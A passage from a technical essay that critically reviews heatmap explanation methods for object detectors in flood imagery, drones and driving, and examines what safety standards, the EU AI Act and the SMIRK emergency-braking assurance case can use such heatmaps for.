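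Weinberger and colleagues also apply a threshold and a logarithmic scale before displaying the heatmap. On a linear scale, a pixel with a hundredth of the maximum relevance looks almost black. On a logarithmic scale that runs from a ten-thousandth of the maximum to the maximum, the same pixel has half the full brightness. This could reveal weak context spread over a large area, such as the dog behind the frisbee, but it could equally make noise look important, and the threshold might remove both the context and the noise.

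### An outlier warning in flood images

After a flood, rescuers can use drone images to find water and stranded cars. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) explain two networks for this task: PIDNet, which labels flooded pixels, and YOLOv6, which finds cars. They worry that emergency teams will not trust a system whose decisions they cannot inspect. They also discuss wildfires, but all their experiments use flood images.

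PIDNet needed a new propagation rule because it contains gates. A gate multiplies a signal by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the image. Heydari and colleagues pass all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. For example, if a signal of 4 is multiplied by a gate of 0.5, the output is 2, and a relevance of 2 goes entirely to the signal. The heatmap therefore cannot show which pixels opened or closed the gate, just as it cannot show which pixels determined the attention weights when LRP treats them as constants.

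For cars, they used a method called prototypical concept-based explanations, which extends concept relevance propagation:

1. For every car detection in the training data, add up the relevance of each channel in one layer. This gives a list of numbers per detection.
2. Sort the lists into clusters. The centre of each cluster is a prototype.
3. Compute the same list for a new detection and compare it with the nearest prototype.
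4. Flag the detection as an outlier if its list is unusual.

The training detections fell into four clusters: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry vehicles. The blurry group made up 11% of the training samples, and the researchers suggest warning users when a new detection falls into that group. They took the prototypes from the first block of the network, where channels usually respond to colours and simple edges. That may be why the clusters differ mainly in colour.

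In one validation image, the detector mistook a roof window for a white car. A channel that the researchers named "white vehicle side windows" received far more relevance than in the nearest prototype, and the method flagged the detection as an outlier. Such flags are attractive for safety work because they don't depend on a person noticing something odd in a picture.

The paper concludes that the method can detect outlier predictions, but it shows only this one caught error. Even if the case had been picked at random, one success in one attempt would be compatible with a catch rate as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a rate of at least 90%, the method would have to catch 29 randomly chosen errors in a row.

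The detector made plenty of errors to test. Its F1 score for cars, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.571, or about three errors for every two correct detections. A full count would also include correct detections that the method flagged, since a real but unusual vehicle, such as a tractor, might also be an outlier. Missed cars need a separate method because a car without a detection has no list to compare.

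Heydari and colleagues ran a larger test of the channel rankings. They switched channels off and on in order of relevance and averaged the results over 100 samples. Rankings by LRP with the epsilon rule, by gradients and by Grad-CAM all did well, while ranking by activation was only slightly better than a random order. This is consistent with Dreyer and colleagues' view that activation is a poor guide. The test supports the channel rankings but does not show how many faults they reveal. The researchers also did not retrain either network.

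### Drones and aerial photographs

Hardware on a drone has little memory and battery power, so its detector has to be small. *DetDSHAP* (Hogan and Aouf, 2025) addresses this constraint and the concern that a remote operator or safety auditor cannot see why a detector made a decision. The method works backward through every layer of YOLOv5, as LRP does, but measures contributions relative to reference images, as DeepLIFT does.

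The seed covers every candidate box that overlaps a target box by at least 0.7, so the heatmap explains a group of near-duplicate boxes rather than a single box. The target can also be a box that an annotator drew around an object the detector missed, but by the formula, the seed is empty if no candidate reaches the required overlap.

Hogan and Aouf compared DetDSHAP's heatmaps with those of Karasmanoglou and colleagues' LRP for YOLOv5, using a test they call the wrapping game. The test draws a polygon around the highest-valued pixels and measures how well it matches the object's annotated outline. LRP scored higher over all detections, but when the detector's confidence was low, LRP's score fell considerably and DetDSHAP's fell less. Hogan and Aouf argue that low-confidence cases matter most because people most need those explained. That seems right, but the test, like the pointing game,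 is biased against context, so LRP's lower score might only mean that the detector relied more on context when its confidence was low.

They also used the contributions to shrink the detectors. They removed the channels with the smallest total contribution, trained the network a little more, and repeated this. After a final round of training, average precision over a range of overlap thresholds was:

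| Data | Parameters before | Parameters after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes from a self-driving platform | 7.0 million | 1.3 million | 70.7% | 68.8% |
| VisDrone, photographs from drones | 46.3 million | 23.9 million | 23.1% | 22.1% |
| COCO | 21.2 million | 6.5 million | 44.1% | 39.1% |

Hogan and Aouf changed their detectors based on an explanation method and measured the effect, but they did it to save computation, not to repair a fault. On VisDrone, the smaller detector missed a larger share of the objects, even though its average precision fell by only one percentage point. For a drone that searches for people, those misses could matter more than the saved memory.

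LRP did much worse as a guide to pruning. On the street scenes, accuracy dropped after the first 10% of channels were removed and never recovered to more than half its original level. Hogan and Aouf take their method's success as proof that it "accurately allocates causal information". This goes too far, because a good ranking of channels does not show that the heatmap is right, as with Dreyer and colleagues' channel tests. LRP's failure may be specific to this implementation, since Hogan and Aouf cite earlier work in which LRP was a good criterion for pruning classifiers.

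*Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery* (Ben Hassine, 2025), a student project at the German Aerospace Center, used masking and gradient methods instead of LRP. The YOLOv11 detector was trained on aerial photographs with about 216,000 annotated vehicles. The heatmaps suggested that it relied mainly on roofs, shadows and context. In some missed detections, nearby buildings appeared to have lowered the score.

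Ben Hassine offers these findings as a starting point for improving the detector. Reliance on shadows suggests a hazard, since cars cast almost none under thick cloud. Comparing miss rates on sunny and cloudy days would show whether this reliance matters, and repeating the comparison after retraining would show whether the retraining had helped.

### What people prefer

The D-RISE paper tested whether heatmaps help the people who read them. It compared heatmaps from two detectors, YOLOv3 and the much less accurate YOLOv3-Tiny, for 242 objects that both had found correctly, so that nobody could tell the better detector from its output. Thirty-two people recruited online judged which of the two heatmaps was the better explanation, and each object received five answers.

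People preferred the heatmap from the more accurate detector in 50.2% of cases and the other heatmap in 27.4%. In the rest, they presumably saw no clear difference. The developers describe this as a test of trust, and the result suggests that heatmaps carry some information about which detector is better. But every detection in the test was correct, so the participants had no errors to catch. They may have liked heatmaps that fitted the object more neatly, in which case the test measured plausibility rather than trust.

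*DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolkit for explaining detectors and reports a study in which 52 people compared explanation methods. The participants included researchers, students, software engineers and office secretaries. Each saw seven pairs of heatmaps for the same detection, labelled "Robot A" and "Robot B", and rated which was better. Padmanabhan and colleagues treated each answer as a game between two methods and ranked the methods with the Elo system used in chess.

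The methods were guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps over noisy copies of an image. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe people's preferences as consistent with their deletion and insertion tests. However, the first places agree for only one of the three detectors:

| Detector | People's first choice | First in the deletion and insertion tests |
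|---|---|---|
| SSD | Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad |
| EfficientDet-D0 | Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad |
| Faster R-CNN | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | Guided backpropagation without SmoothGrad |

Each of the 52 participants gave seven answers, for a total of 364 comparisons. With three detectors and six possible pairs of methods, that is only about 20 comparisons per pair on each detector, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The top-ranked method overall is also a version of guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that they asked for a subjective judgement, which may not match what the detector used.

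In the other task, people chose the most understandable of four designs for combining the heatmaps of all the detections in a photograph. In 89 of the 156 answers, they chose a design that draws a polygon around each object's important pixels. They rejected all four designs in 18 answers, mostly when a photograph had more than nine detections or more than three overlapping ones. A busy crossing can easily have that many, so an engineer might do better to show one detection at a time.

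Researchers can read too much into a heatmap. In one example from *DExT*, EfficientDet labelled a dog "cat". Padmanabhan and colleagues saw the shape of a long tail in the heatmap and wrote that it was "clear the model is imagining a long tail for the dog". They also noticed that the heatmap highlighted a striped background along the dog's body. Covering the stripes and running the detector again would have tested whether they caused the mistake, but the paper reports no such test.

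### Where people look

Eye tracking records what people attend to without relying on their opinions. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people to look for cars, trucks and buses in photographs of traffic. Participants pressed a key when they thought they had found every vehicle, then clicked on the places where they had seen them. Forty-nine people searched one set of 160 photographs, and 27 searched another set of the same size. The researchers blurred the eye fixations into a gaze map for each photograph.

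The researchers compared the gaze maps with heatmaps for YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and related gradient methods, not LRP. The researchers then ran the same deletion and insertion tests on the gaze maps, as if they too were explanations of the detectors.

The gaze maps did better than the heatmaps in most of the insertion tests, and also in the deletion tests on YOLOv5s. This is surprising because the participants knew nothing about the detectors. Liu and colleagues suggest that people and detectors may use similar information and that the heatmaps show it poorly. For image classifiers, however, the heatmaps did better.

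The smoothness of the gaze maps may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. A gaze map consists of smooth patches on the vehicles, so the insertion test restores large, intact pieces of each car. The gradient heatmaps were fragmented, especially for Faster R-CNN, so the test restored scattered pieces that a detector may not recognise. Blurring the heatmaps by the same amount as the gaze maps before testing would show how much of the gap comes from smoothness. The test also combined all the objects in a photograph, so it provides little evidence on whether gaze can explain one detection.

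A map's similarity to gaze is a poor substitute for a test of its faithfulness. Across individual photographs, the correlation between similarity to gaze and faithfulness measured by insertion was 0.18 for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation. When the researchers measured faithfulness by deletion, neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

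Gaze also depends on the task. In the classifier experiments, the gaze of people who had to explain a label matched the heatmaps better than the gaze of people who only had to name the object. Gaze maps also depend on how researchers process the recordings. *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents* (2021) compares Grad-CAM heatmaps with the gaze of drivers who had between three months and 18 years of experience. It uses every recorded gaze point instead of only the fixations, although this adds a little noise. A gaze map also shows only where the eyes pointed, and a driver can notice a pedestrian without looking straight at her.

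Liu and colleagues then adjusted their heatmaps to resemble gaze. Their method learns eight numbers that control how strongly it weights and smooths the gradients and activations. On new traffic photographs, the correlation with gaze rose above 0.7, and the heatmaps also did better in most of the deletion and insertion tests. For classifiers, the adjustment made the heatmaps more like gaze but usually slightly less faithful.

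Making heatmaps look more human is risky in a safety review, because the engineer is looking for cases where the detector does not behave like a person. This version applies the same eight numbers to every photograph, so it cannot freely change an individual heatmap and probably hides little. A more flexible method trained on the same goal could learn to move the brightness from the zebra stripes to the woman.

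### Preference, trust and catching errors

None of these studies measured whether a heatmap helps someone reject a wrong detection. The user study by Adebayo and colleagues comes closer, because some of its classifiers relied on a planted cue, but participants judged each classifier as a whole rather than its individual outputs.

Trust and accuracy can move in different directions. Suppose that operators review 100 detections, of which 20 are wrong, first without heatmaps and then a comparable set with them:

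| | Correct detections approved (of 80) | Wrong detections approved (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without heatmaps | 68 | 8 | 80 |
| With heatmaps | 78 | 14 | 84 |

In this invented example, the operators trust the detector more and make more correct decisions overall, but they approve 14 wrong detections instead of 8. The heatmaps would look like a success if judged only by a trust survey or overall accuracy. A safety trial therefore has to report wrong approvals separately. It should also include missed objects, which do not appear in a list of detections to approve.

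A useful trial would give some participants heatmaps that belong to a different detection. If approvals rose just as much in that group, people would be responding to the presence of a heatmap rather than its content. The trial should also set a realistic time limit. An engineer investigating a failure may have an hour for one heatmap, but a drone operator may have a few seconds, and reading the heatmap could take attention away from the photograph.

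## What safety standards and assurance cases can use a heatmap for

An engineer can investigate a heatmap that looks suspicious, but an assessor has to decide whether a car is safe enough for the road. The assessor's main document is an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards and laws influence what that argument must cover, and some also call for explanations.

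### Standards for road vehicles

The 2022 standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a person in a dark coat. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) outlines its process. The developer analyses the risks, looks for conditions that trigger each hazard, tests the system in known hazardous scenarios, and then searches for unknown ones. If too much risk remains, the developer changes the system and starts again. Heatmaps could help the developer find triggering conditions. For example, if they show that a detector relies on zebra stripes, an unmarked road may be a triggering condition. But no step in this outline requires an explanation of a network's output.

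*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers machine learning in production vehicles. Its scope includes properties of AI systems that can support "a convincing safety assurance claim", but excludes the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. It may soon change, because ISO has listed it as "to be revised" since February 2026.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to write an assurance case. It does not prescribe a technology, so the developer has to justify the choice of evidence.

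### Aviation rules

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is more explicit about who needs an explanation. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, it says that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, and that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

EASA guidance on machine-learning applications puts explainability used during development and after operations under "AI assurance", and covers human factors in a separate chapter. LRP seems better suited to assurance, because a pilot has no time to study a heatmap.

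EASA's rule proposal NPA 2025-07 sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the framework's main elements. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

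### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must describe what information the system can provide to help explain its output.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as a possible aid. A heatmap could be one, but it could also make people rely on the detector too much.

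These articles have little direct effect on cars and aircraft. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to its recitals, high-risk systems under Section B of the Act's Annex I, which includes the laws on motor vehicles and aviation, are "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act. Sector laws will take up requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". For aviation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* contains a new paragraph that obliges rule-makers to take the Act's requirements into account when they regulate AI safety components.

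A hospital's detector is more directly affected, because Section A of the same annex lists the medical device laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk systems in Section A products. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in biometrics, is 2 December 2027.

The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component by requiring that the provider intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A detector for emergency braking has that purpose, but one that only checks the colour of cylinders on a production line probably does not.

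Articles 13 and 14 and the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 do not mention LRP, and a heatmap does not count as proof of safety under any of them. A developer who includes heatmaps in an assurance case therefore has to justify their value as evidence.

### The assurance case for SMIRK

Borg and colleagues published a complete assurance case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK decides whether to brake as follows:

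1. The radar reports an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, a second network called an autoencoder compresses and rebuilds the picture inside the box. A large error in the rebuilt picture means that it does not resemble the training data, and SMIRK rejects the detection.
4. A few written rules check that the detection is physically plausible.
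5. SMIRK brakes if its overall confidence is high enough.

The stated use is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the assurance case consists of 34 items of documentation and evidence, including safety requirements, training data, a development log, test results and the arguments that connect them. The list of items comes from AMLAS, a University of York method for machine-learning assurance cases.

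Engineers who had not helped to develop the detector tested it on 208,884 simulated images. These are three of the main results:

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images, up to 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses in at most 7% of images, up to 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives in at most 0.1% of images, up to 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |

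The detector alone produced too many false positives, so the assurance case depends on the autoencoder, which also makes SMIRK miss more pedestrians. In simulated driving tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake for cones, cubes or other simple shapes.

None of the 34 items of evidence is a heatmap or any other explanation of the detector's outputs, and Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK's models "do not actively explain their outputs". The researchers value interpretability, but mainly for the assessor who reads the case. For example, they chose a simple overlap measure over more complex ones to make the test results easier to follow.

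Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated scenes barely vary, apart from moving clouds. A detector that recognised people only against green fields could therefore still pass the tests. The autoencoder would not flag a new kind of roadside either, because it receives only the contents of the bounding box. Heatmaps might lead an engineer to suspect that the detector relies on the background, which the engineer could test by placing the same pedestrians in front of other backgrounds.

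### What 300 clean heatmaps can support

A developer who wants to claim that a detector does not depend on roadside context to find pedestrians needs a testable definition of dependence. For example, the developer could define the detector as depending on context for a given pedestrian if replacing the roadside in the image pushes the pedestrian's detection score below the threshold. The developer also has to decide before the test which heatmaps count as a warning, such as those with more than 30% of their positive relevance outside the pedestrian's bounding box.

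The developer then samples 300 pedestrians independently from the conditions of intended use, and none of their heatmaps gives a warning. Let p be the share of all pedestrians for whom the detector really depends on context. If heatmaps revealed every such case, the chance of 300 clean heatmaps would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

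p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

So the developer could claim, with 95% confidence, that the detector depends on context for at most about 1% of pedestrians, but the sample can't show that the share is zero.

Heatmaps do not reveal every case, however. If they reveal a share d of the real ones, a sampled pedestrian produces a warning with probability d · p, and the bound becomes 0.0099 / d:

| Share of real cases that heatmaps reveal | Upper bound on context reliance |
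|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 9.9% |
| 0% | No bound |

The 300 heatmaps provide no information about d. Clean results could mean that the detector rarely relies on context, or that the method rarely shows it. More heatmaps would not separate these explanations, because they limit only the product d · p. If a developer assumes that d is 50% because it sounds cautious, the resulting 2% bound on p is justified only if d is actually at least 50%.

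The developer therefore has to measure d on cases in which an intervention has already confirmed that the detector relies on context. Suppose heatmaps give a warning in 20 of 40 such cases. That puts the estimate of d at 50%, but with so few cases the true rate could be lower. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each of the two measurements. The 300 clean heatmaps then limit d · p to at most 1.22%, and the 40 known cases show that d is at least 33.8%. Dividing 1.22% by 33.8% gives an upper bound on p of 3.6%, rather than 2%.

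The known cases must also resemble the ones that matter for safety, because a heatmap may show a planted bright dot more reliably than zebra stripes or a green field. The tests with known causes described earlier do not establish how reliably LRP heatmaps of detectors show them, so a developer would have to measure this for the detector and settings in question.

Sampling can go wrong too. SMIRK's data contain ten images per second, so 300 consecutive images cover half a minute and may show only one person. A better sample would have one image per encounter, from many places. It should also include pedestrians whom the detector missed, because a detector that needs zebra stripes will miss people on unmarked roads, and a sample of successful detections would leave those people out.

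The developer can avoid the problem of d by testing the detector directly. If the developer replaces the roadside in 300 independently sampled photographs and no score falls below the threshold, the upper bound is about 1% without any heatmaps. It is difficult to make the new backgrounds realistic and varied enough to expose the reliance. Heatmaps can suggest which parts of the roadside to change first, but the edited photographs provide stronger evidence.

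Whether 1% or 2% is acceptable depends on what else could prevent a collision, such as a second sensor or an attentive driver. If a car meets 100 pedestrians a day, 2% means two people a day whom it could miss in the wrong surroundings.

### Three uses and their records

Heatmaps are easiest to justify when engineers use them to form hypotheses during development. If a heatmap wrongly suggests that the detector relies on a railing, the engineer loses an hour testing the idea on a retouched photograph. The risk is that engineers will stop looking for faults when a heatmap shows nothing suspicious. A record of which suggestions tests confirmed and which they refuted is useful because it shows how often a warning is right, though not how many faults the heatmaps missed.

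A developer who uses heatmaps to support a claim in an assurance case should fix the settings before sampling and report all the heatmaps, along with the measured detection rate and the intervention tests. An independent reviewer should recompute some of the heatmaps, because people can alter a heatmap without changing the detector's output. SMIRK's assurance case already separates testing from development in this way.

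After an incident, an investigator can compute a heatmap for the image that the detector processed, if the car saved it. The saved image should be the exact input to the network, because video compression changes pixels. A single heatmap can suggest a cause but cannot show how common the problem is. An investigator who already knows what happened can also easily read a convincing explanation into the heatmap, so they should compare it with heatmaps from similar scenes in which the detector worked, and then test the suspected cause.

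The fault may also lie outside the detector. In the SMIRK tests up to 50 m, the detector alone missed the pedestrian in 165 images, and adding the autoencoder raised this to 2,927. About 94% of the complete system's misses were therefore pedestrians whom the detector had found and the autoencoder had rejected. A heatmap of the pedestrian score could look normal in those cases. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it, so the image that triggered the rejection may come well before the last one.

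All three uses need the same basic records, but in different detail:

| Record | Finding hypotheses | Supporting a claim | Explaining an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation rule | The rule for each layer | The same, fixed before sampling | The rules from the assurance case, plus any others tried |
| Seed | The box, the output and the starting value | The procedure that chooses them, including for missed pedestrians | The raw candidate box, its score and what later steps did with it |
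| Contrast class | The classes subtracted and their weights, or "none" | One choice for the whole sample | The class that the detector reported, and the plain heatmap as well |
| Display scaling | The colour range and any threshold | One scale for all pictures, plus the unscaled values | The same scale as in the comparison scenes, plus the unscaled values |
| Software version | The detector's weights and the LRP code | Proof that the weights match the released detector | The exact version in the vehicle, including image preparation |

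A detector's name alone does not identify its version. Borg and colleagues describe a YOLOv5 network with Leaky ReLU, an activation that passes a small fraction of each negative value, while other versions of YOLOv5 use SiLU. The same LRP code may treat the two activations differently. SMIRK's detector has only one class, so a contrastive heatmap would have to use the negated-weights form, and the record should state that it does.

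### Should a safety-critical system use an opaque detector at all?

Rudin (2019) objects to this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation added afterwards cannot match the model completely, because if it did, the original model would be unnecessary. This argument applies most clearly to methods that build a simpler substitute model. LRP uses the network's own weights and activations, but it also loses information, so two different networks can have identical heatmaps.

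She also criticises heatmaps because they show which part of an image a network uses but not what it does with that part. In her example, a photograph of a dog produces very similar heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Contrastive LRP and concept relevance propagation partly answer these criticisms, but neither makes the network's full calculation understandable.

As an alternative for images, Rudin points to a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. The comparisons produce the score, so a person can inspect the actual basis of the decision. The network's accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks, but it was a classifier, not an object detector.

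The usual reply is that no interpretable detector of comparable accuracy is available. A detector must find an unknown number of objects, at any size and position, within a fraction of a second, and a less accurate one could miss more pedestrians. If the reply is correct, requiring an interpretable detector could lead to more deaths.

This reply conflicts with Rudin's position less than it seems. One rule she proposes would forbid an opaque model only where an interpretable one performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require developers of opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task. Both proposals depend on how well the two kinds of model perform, which a developer can measure for the stated use. Borg and colleagues chose their YOLOv5 model for its balance of speed and accuracy, and their paper reports no comparison with an interpretable detector.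 A simpler model might have been good enough for their case, which involved one pedestrian on an empty road.

In 2026, the widely used YOLO and DETR families still consist of deep networks whose calculations nobody can follow step by step. The reply is therefore right about common practice, but that does not prove that an interpretable detector could not match them. Even if the reply is right, it only justifies using an opaque detector, not trusting its heatmaps, and the assurance case still needs tests and limits on use.

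Developers can follow part of Rudin's advice by keeping the software around the detector readable. For example, one of SMIRK's rules is that pedestrians do not fly, and an assessor can check it by reading it. Someone also has to examine what the rules imply on the road, because the Tempe car had a rule that could be inspected too, and it assumed no destination for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.
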